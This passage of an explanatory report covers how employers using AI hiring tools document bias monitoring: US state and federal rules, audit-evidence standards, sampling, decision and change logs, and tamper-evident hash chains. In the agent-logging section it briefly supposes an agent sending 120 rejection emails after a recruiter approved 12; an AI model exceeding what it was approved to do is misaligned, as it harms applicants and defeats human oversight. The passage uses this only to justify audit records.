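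The Chamber also objected to having to name every source of personal data, including a data broker's suppliers, and asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the date the first duties take effect. In its earlier *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (2026), it complained that Colorado's definitions are broader than California's and Connecticut's. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar complaints from technology and banking groups about the short timetable and possible conflicts with existing law. In a letter accompanying the October draft, the attorney general's department promised to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber pointed out that this promise does not bind later decisions.

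On the consumer side, EPIC (a privacy research and advocacy organisation), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay called the proposed rules a positive step but objected that they still let deployers evade responsibility. For example, an employer that rebuts the presumption for a decision no longer owes that applicant a notice or a human review, and nobody outside the company might ever examine the evidence it relied on.

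Enforcement is on hold. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the 2024 law, and the attorney general agreed to wait before enforcing it. The court's order, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, also covers any law that replaced the 2024 one in the same session. It bars enforcement for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. Staney reports that the hold still applied in early December.

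As worded, the order delays enforcement and also shields violations committed while the hold lasts. An employer that sends no notices in January 2027 might never face a penalty for it. Neglecting records is riskier because the employer must keep them for three years. If the hold ends during that time, the attorney general could argue that a file still missing in 2028 is a new violation.

The law also gives companies 60 days to cure a violation if the attorney general considers a cure possible, though this provision expires in 2030. An employer can use that time to rewrite a defective notice, but not to create a contemporaneous record of an undocumented review.

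### Federal employment and credit law

Under the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, employers with more than 100 employees should determine at least once a year whether their hiring for each job has an adverse impact on any race, sex or ethnic group that makes up at least 2% of the local labour force or the relevant workforce. If the overall process has an adverse impact, they should also keep figures for each component, such as a screening tool, and continue collecting them for two years after the impact disappears. If the overall process shows no adverse impact, the guidelines do not call for component records. The example tool could therefore advance women at three-quarters of the rate for men without this appearing in the employer's records, as long as later interviews offset the difference.

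EEOC regulations require private employers to keep applications and other hiring records for one year after making the record or the hiring decision, whichever is later. After someone files a charge, the employer must keep the relevant records until the case ends. These regulations do not depend on the guidelines that the EEOC intends to withdraw.

The withdrawal is part of a federal retreat from disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even if unintended. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases the lowest priority the law allows. The EEOC then told its offices to close pending charges based solely on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against employment discrimination, so an executive order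 cannot remove it.

This makes a federal investigator less likely to request an employer's monthly selection rates, but a plaintiff's lawyer may demand them years later. Title VII also bars employers from responding to a bad result by adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex, so the file should show that any correction changed the tool for everyone.

Federal regulators have retreated further in credit. In July 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, stopped examining them for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, to remove disparate-impact liability under that Act from July 2026. Intentional discrimination remains unlawful, and the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages under a 2015 Supreme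 Court ruling.

Lenders must still give rejected applicants specific reasons. For consumer credit, they must also keep the application and the information used to assess it for 25 months after notifying the applicant. Lenders therefore have data they can use to compare outcomes, even though their federal regulators have largely stopped asking them to.

### Banks and insurers

Bank supervisors also issue guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or that staff misuse. The Federal Reserve and the OCC first published it in 2011, and they revised it with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in April 2026. Under the guidance, banks should keep an inventory of models, have people independent of the developers validate them, monitor their performance and document changes. The revised version is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes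 generative AI and AI agents but still covers conventional credit-scoring models. The guidance is not binding, and it is meant to protect the bank rather than the borrower. A model can predict losses accurately and still produce a much lower approval rate for one group than for another. However, a bank can add group comparisons to its model inventory and monitoring reports without building a separate system.

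State regulators supervise insurers and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Under the NAIC's 2023 model bulletin, which about half the states have adopted, regulators expect insurers to have a written programme for governing AI, and examiners may ask for documents about testing for errors, bias and unfair discrimination. In 2026 twelve states began to pilot the NAIC's AI Systems Evaluation Tool, an examination questionnaire. It covers how widely an insurer uses AI, how it governs that use, and the details of its high-risk systems and their data. The tool creates no new legal duty, but it gives examiners in different states a common list of questions, and an insurer that has never tested for bias would have little to report in response.

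A 2021 Colorado statute forbids insurers to use outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate, and requires them to show the insurance commissioner how they test for such discrimination. SB 26-189 treats insurers subject to that statute as already compliant with its own requirements in their insurance business, but not in hiring. A Colorado insurer may therefore have to test its pricing model for bias but not its model for screening job applicants.

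### Duties, records and retention periods

An employer that hires in several states could keep all its decision records for four years, as California requires, which would also meet Colorado's and the EEOC's retention requirements.

| Source of the duty | What it demands | Main record | Minimum retention | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yearly independent bias audit | Published summary | Online until six months after last use | DCWP |
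| California employment rules | Record-keeping; testing counts as evidence | Applications, tool inputs and outputs | Four years | Civil Rights Department; private plaintiffs |
| California privacy rules | Notice, explanation, risk assessment | Risk assessment | Five years, or as long as processing continues if longer | California Privacy Protection Agency; attorney general |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | Notice; no discriminatory effect | None prescribed in the AI amendment | None set in the AI amendment | Department of Human Rights; private plaintiffs |
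| Colorado SB 26-189, deployers | Notices, correction, human review | Records needed to show compliance | Three years after the decision | Attorney general (on hold) |
| Colorado SB 26-189, developers | Documentation and update notices | Version identifiers, changelogs, notices | Three years after creating the record | Attorney general (on hold) |
| EEOC record-keeping regulations | Record-keeping | Applications and hiring records | One year; until the case ends if there is a charge | EEOC |
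| Uniform Guidelines (withdrawal planned) | Yearly check for adverse impact | Results by race, sex and ethnic group | Component data for two years after the impact ends | EEOC and other federal agencies |
| Regulation B, consumer credit | Specific reasons for refusal | Application and information used | 25 months after notification | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau; bank regulators; private plaintiffs |
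| Bank model-risk guidance | Validation and monitoring (not binding) | Model inventory, validation and monitoring reports | None set | Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC, as supervisors |
| NAIC model bulletin, where adopted | Written AI programme | Governance and testing documents | Varies by state | State insurance regulator |

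## What makes evidence adequate to an auditor

European and American laws prescribe many of the records an employer must keep but give little guidance on how convincing those records must be. Auditors judge that by professional standards, most of which deal with company accounts. Audit evidence is the information on which an auditor bases a conclusion. The main American standard on it is *AS 1105*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues the international counterpart, ISA 500, which applies in Ireland as *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500 Audit Evidence* (IAASA, 2023). For subjects other than past financial results, accountants use the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (IAASB, 2013).

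An accountant who checks an employer's bias monitoring would normally follow ISAE 3000. Other bias auditors may not have to follow any of the three standards, but the main tests are the same in all of them and make sense for any kind of record.

### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

Evidence must be sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency concerns quantity. An auditor needs more evidence when an error is more likely, and less when the evidence is better. The PCAOB adds that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. If an employer's database query leaves out some applicants, twelve monthly reports from that query are no more convincing than one.

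Appropriateness is the quality of evidence, meaning its relevance and reliability. Evidence is relevant if it bears on the claim the auditor is testing. Relevance depends partly on the evidence's timing and level of detail. The example employer's combined impact ratio for January to June is not detailed enough to support a claim about version 2 alone.

Relevance also depends on which records the auditor starts from. In an example from IAASA's ISA 500, an auditor checking whether a company may have understated its debts should look at unpaid invoices and later payments, because the list of recorded debts won't show the missing ones. Similarly, an auditor can't find unlogged decisions by reading the screening tool's log. They need a list of applications from another source, such as the confirmation emails the careers website sent.

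### Records made at the time

The reliability of evidence depends on its source and how it was produced. Evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable than a second-hand account. The IAASB's ISAE 3000 also ranks a written record made during a meeting above a later oral account of the discussion.

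A note written at the time of a review is better evidence than a later account, partly because its writer doesn't know what will happen next. A compliance officer who signs off April's result on 5 May can't know that a rejected applicant will sue in November. If the officer first describes the review in November, they may have forgotten the details, and they have a motive to remember a careful investigation. The auditor will therefore want proof of when the officer wrote the note.

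Interviews help an auditor understand a process and discover problems, but the PCAOB does not accept staff's answers alone as sufficient evidence that a control is effective. ISA 500 has nearly the same rule. Missing information can also be evidence, so the auditor takes it into account if managers refuse to confirm in writing that they reviewed every month's result.

These rules have exceptions. An outsider may know little about the subject, and a reviewer's same-day approval is weak evidence if the reviewer approves everything without reading it.

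### Reports the organisation produces itself

Most evidence of bias monitoring comes from the organisation being audited. Under AS 1105, the auditor should test whether such information is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to ensure this. The auditor should also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit.

A report can be accurate without being complete. Suppose a fault in the example employer's query omits 100 of the 340 women the tool rejected in April. The report then shows 60 of 300 women advancing, a selection rate of 20%, the same as the men's. The arithmetic is correct, but the report gives an impact ratio of 1 when the true ratio is 0.75.

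Some of the data may come from the tool's provider. For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, PCAOB (2025) requires auditors to examine electronic information that a company received from outside and then gave to them. The auditor should find out where the information came from and how the company handled it, and then test either whether the company modified it or the controls over its handling. If the provider sends the employer a monthly file of scores, a bias auditor could likewise check for changes by comparing the employer's copy with the provider's.

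The international rules are likely to become stricter. In August, IAASB (2026) proposed a revision of ISA 500, with comments due by 15 December. The Australian standard-setter's summary, AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), says auditors would have to "evaluate" relevance and reliability, which they now only have to "consider". The draft lists five attributes of reliable information: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, credibility and absence of bias. Bias here means a slant in the information, not discrimination against applicants. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) targets the last quarter of 2027 for the final text. The new rules would apply only to periods beginning about 18 months after approval, so they are unlikely to take effect before 2029.

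### Two claims that need different evidence

An employer might ask an auditor to confirm that the monitoring control operated all year or that the system's results were not discriminatory. Employers easily confuse these claims because the same monthly report may appear in the evidence for both.

| | The monitoring control operated all year | The system's results were not discriminatory |
|---|---|---|
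| What the claim is about | What the employer's staff did | What happened to applicants |
| Evidence for it | Policy and calendar; twelve dated results with their counts; sign-offs; a response to each alert | Complete decisions linked to group data; selection rates for each version and hiring stage; statistical tests; proof that the tool measures what the job requires |
| Evidence against it | A missing month, a late sign-off or an alert nobody investigated | A substantial difference between groups that the needs of the job do not justify |

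ISA 500 makes a similar distinction for a company's stock. Evidence that the goods exist is no substitute for evidence of their value.

The impact ratio alone doesn't show whether the example employer monitored its tool. From January to March the ratio was 0.95, and it would have been 0.95 even if nobody had calculated it. From April to June it was 0.75, meaning the tool advanced women at three-quarters of the rate for men. The control would still have worked in those months if the employer had calculated the ratio on time, recorded it, raised an alert and investigated it as its policy required.

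The claim about discrimination is also harder to establish. An impact ratio of 0.75 doesn't prove unlawful discrimination in the United States, because the employer may still have a business-necessity defence. A ratio of 0.95 for women doesn't measure outcomes for older applicants or for women of a particular race.

Under ISAE 3000, an auditor should accept an engagement only if there are suitable criteria, meaning benchmarks that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "Not discriminatory" by itself is too vague to meet that test. "The impact ratio for women was at least 0.8 in every quarter, calculated separately for each version" comes much closer, although the auditor would still have to consider whether covering only sex would mislead readers.

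The evidence an auditor needs also depends on the type of engagement. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the claim is right. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor does less work and reports only whether they noticed anything suggesting that the claim is materially wrong. An employer that commissions limited assurance may therefore receive a clean report even if the auditor never tested whether the monthly review worked.

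### Testing the monthly review

Even a well-designed control may fail in practice. For a reasonable assurance engagement, the IAASB requires auditors to evaluate the design of relevant controls and to do more than ask staff whether the organisation has put them in place. One completed review may be enough to show that a control is in place. If auditors intend to rely on the control, they must also test its operating effectiveness.

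| Part of the review | Evidence of good design | Evidence that it worked all year |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Approved text with the measure, the limit and the reviewer's role | Dated versions that establish which text applied each month |
| Calendar | A due date for every month | Twelve completion dates |
| Input data | A written rule for which applications to include | Each month's data, with a total that matches the applications received |
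| Calculation | A formula that someone has tested | Counts and ratios that the auditor can reproduce |
| Reviewer's sign-off | A reviewer who does not run the calculation | Dated approvals and any questions the reviewer asked |
| Follow-up | A rule for who investigates an alert, and by when | An investigation and a decision for every alert |

The employer's review could pass every test in the right-hand column and still be useless. Suppose its policy compares the selection rates of men and women across all applications since 1 January and sets the limit at 0.8. The tool's monthly ratio has been 0.75 since April, but the cumulative ratio falls only gradually, from 0.95 in March to 0.90 in April, 0.87 in May and 0.85 in June. If version 2 kept the same selection rates until December, the ratio for the whole year would be exactly 0.80, and the employer would have completed twelve punctual reviews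 without an alert. The auditor can find this design fault by reading the policy.

IAASA's ISA 500 advises auditors to identify, before testing a control, what would indicate that it worked and what would count as a deviation. Here, deviations might include a sign-off after the due date, or a data total that doesn't match the number of applications. There are only twelve reviews a year, so the auditor can examine them all. Watching staff carry out one review adds little, because people may take more care when an auditor is present.

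If March's review is missing, the employer can still calculate March's ratio in December. That completes the statistics, but the control still failed, because nobody could have acted on the result in April. The employer should label the calculation as late and explain why the review was missing.

ISAE 3000 also cautions that assurance about a period is generally harder to obtain than assurance about a single date, and that a conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period the auditor examined. For example, twelve good reviews this year do not show that the employer will carry out the review due next January.

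### What a sample of 60 decisions can show

The example employer makes 12,000 decisions a year, so an auditor comparing decision records with applicants' original files will usually check only some of them. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to less than 100% of the items to evaluate some characteristic of the whole. The auditor needs a random sample to quantify the uncertainty in that evaluation.

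Suppose the auditor draws 60 applications at random from an independent list and finds a decision record for every one. Some of the other 11,940 may still lack a record. If *r* is the share of all applications without one, the chance of finding no gap in the sample is (1 − *r*)⁶⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *r* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *r*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 0.049

The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 4.9% of applications lack a record. That still allows for more than 580 missing records. If all of them belonged to rejected women, and version 2 ran until December at the same rates, leaving them out would raise the year's impact ratio from 0.80 to 0.91.

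If one of the 60 records were missing, the upper limit would rise to about 7.7%. Lowering the limit to 1% would require a sample of 299 applications with no missing records. A random sample can also miss a short failure. If the tool logged nothing for one week, the sample of 60 would have nearly a one-in-three chance of including no applications from that week. Software could detect the failure by comparing the number of applications with the number of log entries for every week of the year.

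Auditors may also pick particular items, such as decisions made just after version 2 went live, but under AS 1105 they cannot project the results to all decisions. Sixty files the employer chose would be even weaker evidence.

The sample is of little use for testing the tool for bias. It would contain about 24 women. Version 1 would advance four or five of them, and version 2 would advance three or four. A difference of one woman could easily be due to chance, so the auditor needs the full set of decisions to compare groups.

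### Recalculating a month from the raw records

Re-performance means that the auditor independently carries out a procedure that the company's staff originally performed. For April's review, the auditor would:

1. Obtain April's decision records directly from the tool's log, without using the compliance department's spreadsheet.
2. Check that the log contains 1,000 applications, using a count from another system.
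3. Add each applicant's sex from the group data and set aside the 100 people who did not state it, if the policy treats them that way.
4. Count the men and women who applied and advanced, which gives 100 of 500 men and 60 of 400 women.
5. Calculate the selection rates, 20% and 15%, and the impact ratio, 0.75.
6. Compare these figures with the result the employer saved and with any alert it raised.

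Calculating the ratio from the log is more demanding than recalculation, which checks only the arithmetic. If the employer's query had omitted 100 rejected women, an auditor who recalculated the ratio from the report's counts would confirm the wrong answer of 1. An auditor who started from the log would get 0.75 and discover the omission.

A mismatch can occur without anyone falsifying the report. The employer may have counted an applicant who applied twice as one person, or a recruiter may have changed some decisions after the report date. The employer should be able to explain the difference from its records, which is easier if it saved the query and the data along with the result.

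Re-performance is impossible if the employer has deleted the decisions or never recorded them. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 machine-learning projects on GitHub whose code or discussions showed some concern for responsible AI. Of 5,733 calls to software libraries for responsible AI, only 118 (2.1%) concerned fairness, and the projects' logs did not include fairness metrics. Public code projects may differ from commercial hiring tools, but the finding gives employers a reason to check what a tool logs before they buy it. If an impact ratio is missing, an auditor can calculate it later from decisions and group data, but can't use them to establish that anyone looked at the ratio at the time.

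### AI checklists, frameworks and certificates

General audit standards do not specify which records an AI system should have. The checklist in *AI Auditing*, published by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, is more specific. Galdon Clavell prepared it for the board's pool of outside experts in January 2023, and it isn't the board's official position. It prompts an inspector to look for log files, a record of past incidents, and a version history that includes the training parameters. For bias, it suggests starting with the difference and the ratio between two groups' rates. For version 2 of the example tool, the difference is five percentage points and the ratio is 0.75.

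Many of the checklist's questions are about whether a document or procedure exists, so a "yes" is mainly evidence of design. The checklist goes further by proposing periodic follow-up reports after the first audit, which should provide guarantees that the developers have continued to test for bias. It also proposes an "adversarial audit", in which auditors can gather their own evidence by collecting results from the people affected or submitting invented profiles, partly to check that the company's information is complete and accurate.

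Galdon Clavell also expects auditors to propose solutions and monitor how the company applies them, and notes that financial auditors do not do this. This involvement may help applicants sooner, but it makes the auditor somewhat less independent at the next audit.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, published an AI accountability framework in 2021, with questions and audit procedures for governance, data, performance and monitoring. Under its monitoring section, organisations should plan continuous or routine checks and document the results and any corrective action. An auditor can use the framework to decide what to ask for, but still has to judge whether the answers are reliable.

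ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its development or use of AI. To meet it, an organisation must decide what to monitor, how and when, and keep evidence of the results. Independent bodies can certify that an organisation meets the standard, and ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for those bodies.

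Critics object that certifying a management system provides little evidence about outcomes. Diakopoulos distinguishes audits of an organisation's governance from audits of the model and of its application in context, and certifying a management system is an audit of governance. The example employer could choose the year-to-date ratio as its measure, calculate it faithfully every month and present this to a certifier as a working process. A good certifier might question the choice, but the certificate would not show that women advanced at three-quarters of the rate for men.

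The objection is sound where an employer offers a certificate as proof that its tool treats applicants fairly. A certificate is better evidence that monitoring took place, because an outsider has examined the process. But the certifier may have looked at only some of the organisation's AI systems, so an examiner should ask whether the certificate covers the hiring tool, which months' reviews the certifier inspected, and when. The date matters because a certifier who last visited in February has not seen any review of version 2.

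## Recording decisions and changes, and protecting the records

To recalculate April's impact ratio, an auditor needs the tool's log to contain the right facts about each decision. Explaining a fall in the ratio also requires a record of what changed. The employer must be able to show that nobody rewrote these records.

### The decision record

The example employer's tool should write a record whenever it produces a result. This table gives the record for a woman the tool rejected on 10 June:

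| Field | Entry | What an examiner can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 5,312 | Spot gaps in the sequence |
| Time | 10 June, 14:32:07 UTC | Place the decision before or after a change |
| Applicant pseudonym | P-48213 | Link the decision to group data |
| Job and stage | Payroll clerk, first screening | Compare people who faced the same test |
| Version | 2 | Calculate results for each version |
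| Input reference | Location and hash of the application file | Retrieve exactly what the tool read |
| Score | 61 | Compare scores between groups |
| Threshold | 65 | Check that the result follows from the score |
| Result | Not advanced | Count selections |
| Human action | Recruiter R7 read the application and agreed, 15:10 | See whether a person reviewed the result |
| Reason | No experience of payroll software | Compare the reasons given for men and women |

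The hash is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents, so an examiner can tell whether the file has changed since the hash was recorded. The log omits the applicant's sex because the recruiters and engineers who read it don't need that information. When the compliance department compares groups, it can use the pseudonym to add each applicant's sex.

Each record needs the version number of the system that produced the score. The release date isn't enough to identify the version, because companies often release a new version to a small share of users first, so two versions may be running on the same day. The score and threshold should be in separate fields so that, if women's selection rate falls, an auditor can tell whether their scores dropped or the employer raised the threshold.

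The recruiter acted 38 minutes after the tool, so the last two fields belong in a second entry that refers to the first. Corrections also belong in new entries, so if the recruiter changes the decision a week later, the employer should add an entry and leave the original unchanged. If nobody reviewed a result, the employer should record "no review", because an empty field could also mean that the software failed to record a review.

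### The change record

Suppose that version 2 is a new scoring model from the tool's provider. The employer's change record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 1 April, 00:05 UTC |
| What changed | Scoring model, from version 1 to version 2; threshold stays at 65 |
| Exact configuration | Location and hash of the settings file |
| Reason | The provider reports that the new model better predicts who passes interviews |
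| Test results | Provider's accuracy report, 20 March; no comparison of men and women |
| Approver | Head of recruitment, 30 March |
| Waiver | Head of compliance waived the bias test before release, 30 March, because the model arrived late |
| Conditions | Compare men's and women's selection rates for April by 5 May |
| Authority to restore version 1 | Head of recruitment or head of compliance |

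An examiner can learn from the waiver that nobody compared men and women before the release, who accepted that risk, and when the permission ran out. Without it, an examiner might read "version 2 approved" and assume that the employer had run its usual tests. The condition has a date, so software can send a reminder if 5 May passes without a result.

If an employer skips a test without recording the decision, a plaintiff can still point to the missing test report, and the employer will have no record of its reasons or of the check it ordered instead. An employer may hesitate to write the decision down, since a plaintiff could also use that record against it.

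### Language models and agents

If a language model reads the applications, its results also depend on the prompt, the settings that control how varied its answers are, and any documents it retrieves. Ojewale and colleagues would keep each version of the prompts, document indexes, tool definitions and safety rules, and record who changed them and when. By that standard, rewriting one sentence of the prompt creates a new version of the screening tool. They propose saving only enough of the technical settings to understand the system's behaviour.

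If a tool uses a language model with retrieved documents, its decision record should identify the prompt version and the documents, and include the model's full answer. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so an auditor can't rely on rerunning it to recover a lost answer.

Suppliers also update models without telling their customers. An employer that requests a model by a general name over the internet may get a different model next week. It can request a fixed, dated version and log the identifier returned with each answer, but it has to trust the supplier that the identifier is correct. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype for recording AI decisions that has the same weakness, because it does not verify the model identity it receives. As a check, the employer could have the model score the same 50 invented applications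 every day. If the scores shift on a day when no change was recorded, the employer has grounds to question the supplier, although this test will miss updates that affect only other kinds of application.

An agent, a system that carries out tasks by using software tools, needs a record of each action. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, specify eight fields:

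- the action the model proposed
- the automated rules that checked it, and their verdicts
- any human approval, with the text the approver saw
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the documents and earlier outputs the agent had used
- the versions of the code involved
- any other agent that delegated the task

Keeping the proposed action separate from the executed one matters if, for example, a recruiter approves 12 rejection emails and the agent sends 120. The design leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because it varies between suppliers and their contracts may forbid customers from logging it.

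Separate fields also make records easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated agent logs and looked for one rule check. A text search of a plain log returned 79 events, only one of them correct. A search by field returned only the correct event. They chose the questions themselves, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

### Approvals and technical events in one trail

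The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose, with approvals and technical events in one sequence, has three layers:

- **Capture.** Small programs called emitters send an event to the trail when a training run ends, a release goes live or a setting changes. People enter approvals, waivers and attestations, which are formal statements such as "this evaluation is complete".
- **Store.** The trail accepts new events but no edits, and links the events so that a reader can detect later changes.
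- **Use.** Auditors check that the trail is intact, select the events for one model or period, compare versions and export the evidence. The trail can log these exports too.

Every event has the same core fields, including its time, its type, the person or program responsible, and identifiers for the model, data set and deployment. These identifiers can link events from different companies. An approval must also state its reasons, scope and conditions.

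Approval and release records share a format, so software can check one against the other. For instance, an organisation could require every release to have an earlier approval that covers it. The release of version 2 on 1 April would pass this check because its approval is dated 30 March, but a person would still have to judge whether the waiver was wise.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version, in which a compliance officer can record a waiver in the same file that the training software writes to. This shows that the design is feasible, but they haven't tested whether auditors work better with it. They also warn that a busy system can produce millions of records, which nobody can read without tools to summarise them.

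### What developers log today

Existing tools may supply little of this. Foalem and colleagues listed 20 responsible-AI libraries from research papers and industry, then examined where public code projects called these libraries and what they logged. Privacy accounted for 89.3% of the calls, far more than fairness. The researchers also read 382 issue discussions sampled from 44,877, and only 31 of the 382 dealt with any principle of responsible AI.

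They used the gaps they found in the logs to draw up a list of measurements to record continuously, including fairness between groups and between individuals. They then surveyed practitioners, who confirmed that the list was relevant, but only 22 people replied, a response rate of 0.8%. Those who replied probably cared more about the subject than most, so the survey is weak support. The code analysis is stronger evidence, and projects less interested in responsible AI than these are unlikely to log more.

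Decision records are still needed alongside the list, because a separate program has to calculate each selection rate from those records and add it to the trail as its own event.

### The ISO/IEC logging standard

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, is close to completion. National standards bodies voted on a draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. The draft includes "unwanted bias detection" among the events that trigger a log entry, alongside software errors and human interventions. It also requires technical documentation to justify the choice of events to log and the accuracy of any timestamps, and to specify what the system does if log storage fills up. Each organisation chooses which events to log based on its own risk assessment, so two hiring tools could both follow the draft and keep quite different records.

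*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard for AI system logging, had reached its final draft and that its European companion, prEN 18229-1, had just gone out for comment. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still gives the German version as a final draft. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* says the European standard refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and covers logging for providers' monitoring after launch, events for deployers to monitor, and the content of the instructions for use. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date, six months before the AI Act's duties start for hiring tools, so providers that wait for the final European text will have little time to change their logs.

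### How a hash chain exposes an altered record

Ordinary log files are easy to edit, but a hash chain makes edits detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any record into a code of fixed length. Changing one character of the record produces a very different code, and there is no known practical way to find two records with the same code.

Each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

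*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, recordᵢ is the current record and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash. The first record uses a fixed starting value.

Suppose someone at the example employer changes the score in record 5,312 from 61 to 41 to make the rejection of 10 June look more clear-cut.

1. An auditor recalculates the hash of record 5,312 from the altered text. It doesn't match the stored hash.
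2. If the forger has replaced the stored hash as well, the mismatch moves to record 5,313, because the tool calculated that record's hash from the original one.
3. To hide the change, the forger must recalculate every hash up to the end of the chain, and the final hash will then be different.

Kao (2026) proves the last point in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*. Anyone who could build two different chains of the same length with the same final hash could also find two different inputs with the same hash, which a sound hash function is designed to prevent.

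The weakness is in step 3. By the end of June the chain has 6,000 records, so the forger needs only 689 new hashes, which a computer can calculate in a fraction of a second. If nobody outside the company knows the old final hash, the rewritten chain looks intact. The forger could also cut off the last 200 records, and the remaining 5,800 would still match one another. Digital signatures on the records help only if the forger doesn't have the signing key, and the employer usually holds its own key.

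### Outside timestamps and write-once storage

The employer can make a rewrite detectable by giving the latest hash to someone it doesn't control, which is known as anchoring. If it sends the final hash for June to its outside auditor on 30 June, any later change to records from the first half of the year will produce a hash that doesn't match the auditor's copy.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how much each protection adds by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten points. The hash chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed changes to the last event because there was no later event to reveal a mismatch. Grouping events into sealed batches exposed those changes too. Neither the chain nor the batches ever detected a fork, in which the operator keeps two consistent histories and shows different ones to different people. Comparing the forged history with anchored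 hashes exposed the fork every time.

An anchor protects only the records that existed when the employer made it. With daily anchors, the example employer would have about 33 unprotected decisions at any time. An employer could also delay an anchor to alter the records first, so the recipient should check that each one arrives on time.

Anchors can also prove that a record existed by a given date. If the compliance officer signs off April's result on 5 May and the employer anchors the chain that evening, an auditor can confirm that the sign-off existed by then, because one invented in November would not match the hash from May.

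The recipient can be an auditor, a timestamping service, a public log or a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues built their system around a blockchain, and argue that only a blockchain works when two parties haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust. They accept that a timestamping service or public log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on an auditor, and that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audit. An employer that reports to a known regulator and auditor therefore has little need for a blockchain.

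Write-once storage prevents a file from being changed or deleted before a set date. It complements a hash chain, which can reveal that a record is missing but can't restore it. The protection depends on who controls the storage settings, so the people who run the screening tool should not be able to switch it off.

### Proving one record without revealing the rest

To check a hash chain, an auditor needs every record between the one in question and the next anchor. That is inconvenient if a court wants to see one applicant's record, because the rest contain other people's personal data.

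A Merkle tree, a structure that combines hashes in pairs, lets an employer prove to a court that one record belongs to a set without revealing the other records. With four records, software hashes each one, combines the first two hashes into one and the last two into another, and then combines those into a single hash, the root. The employer anchors the root. To prove that the third record belongs to the set, the employer reveals only that record, the hash of the fourth, and the combined hash of the first two. The court recalculates the root from these and compares it with the anchored one.

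Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. For the employer's 1,000 decisions in April, the proof contains 10 hashes. For a million records it contains about 20, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

### Measured costs

Three prototypes from 2026 provide measurements:

| System | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Typical time to record one event | 48 microseconds |
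| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Storage per event | 512 bytes |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Blockchain fees for 100,000 events, one anchor per 100 | $2.30 on a low-cost network; $6,885 on Ethereum's main network |
| Beshane | Typical time to write a signed record, without waiting for the disk | 142 microseconds |
| Beshane | The same, waiting until the disk confirms | 16 milliseconds |
| Beshane | Time to seal 100,000 records in a signed Merkle tree | 97 milliseconds |
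| Kao | Average time to hash and sign one event | 28 microseconds |
| Kao | Storage for a million events | A few gigabytes |

The gap between Beshane's first two figures comes from making sure records survive a crash. A computer normally holds new data in memory for a moment before writing it to disk. If the tool releases its decision during that moment and the machine fails, the applicant has a result but the employer has no record of it. Beshane's prototype therefore issues a signed receipt that shows whether the record had reached the disk.

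For an employer with 12,000 decisions a year, even the slower method adds just over three minutes of waiting a year. At 512 bytes each, a year of records would take about 6 megabytes. This is too little time and storage to justify leaving a hiring log unprotected, though both could matter for a system that makes thousands of decisions a second.

These figures come from small tests, mostly with simulated data, and the blockchain fees are based on assumed prices. The figures also exclude the staff time needed to connect the tool and manage the signing keys. Published performance claims warrant some scepticism too, because Beshane reports that the released code for an earlier version of the system did not reproduce the speeds claimed for it.

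### False and missing records

All of these methods protect a record only from the moment the software writes it. If a recruiter enters "read the application" without opening it, the chain will preserve that false statement. It will also preserve a wrong version number or a timestamp from a clock that runs an hour slow.

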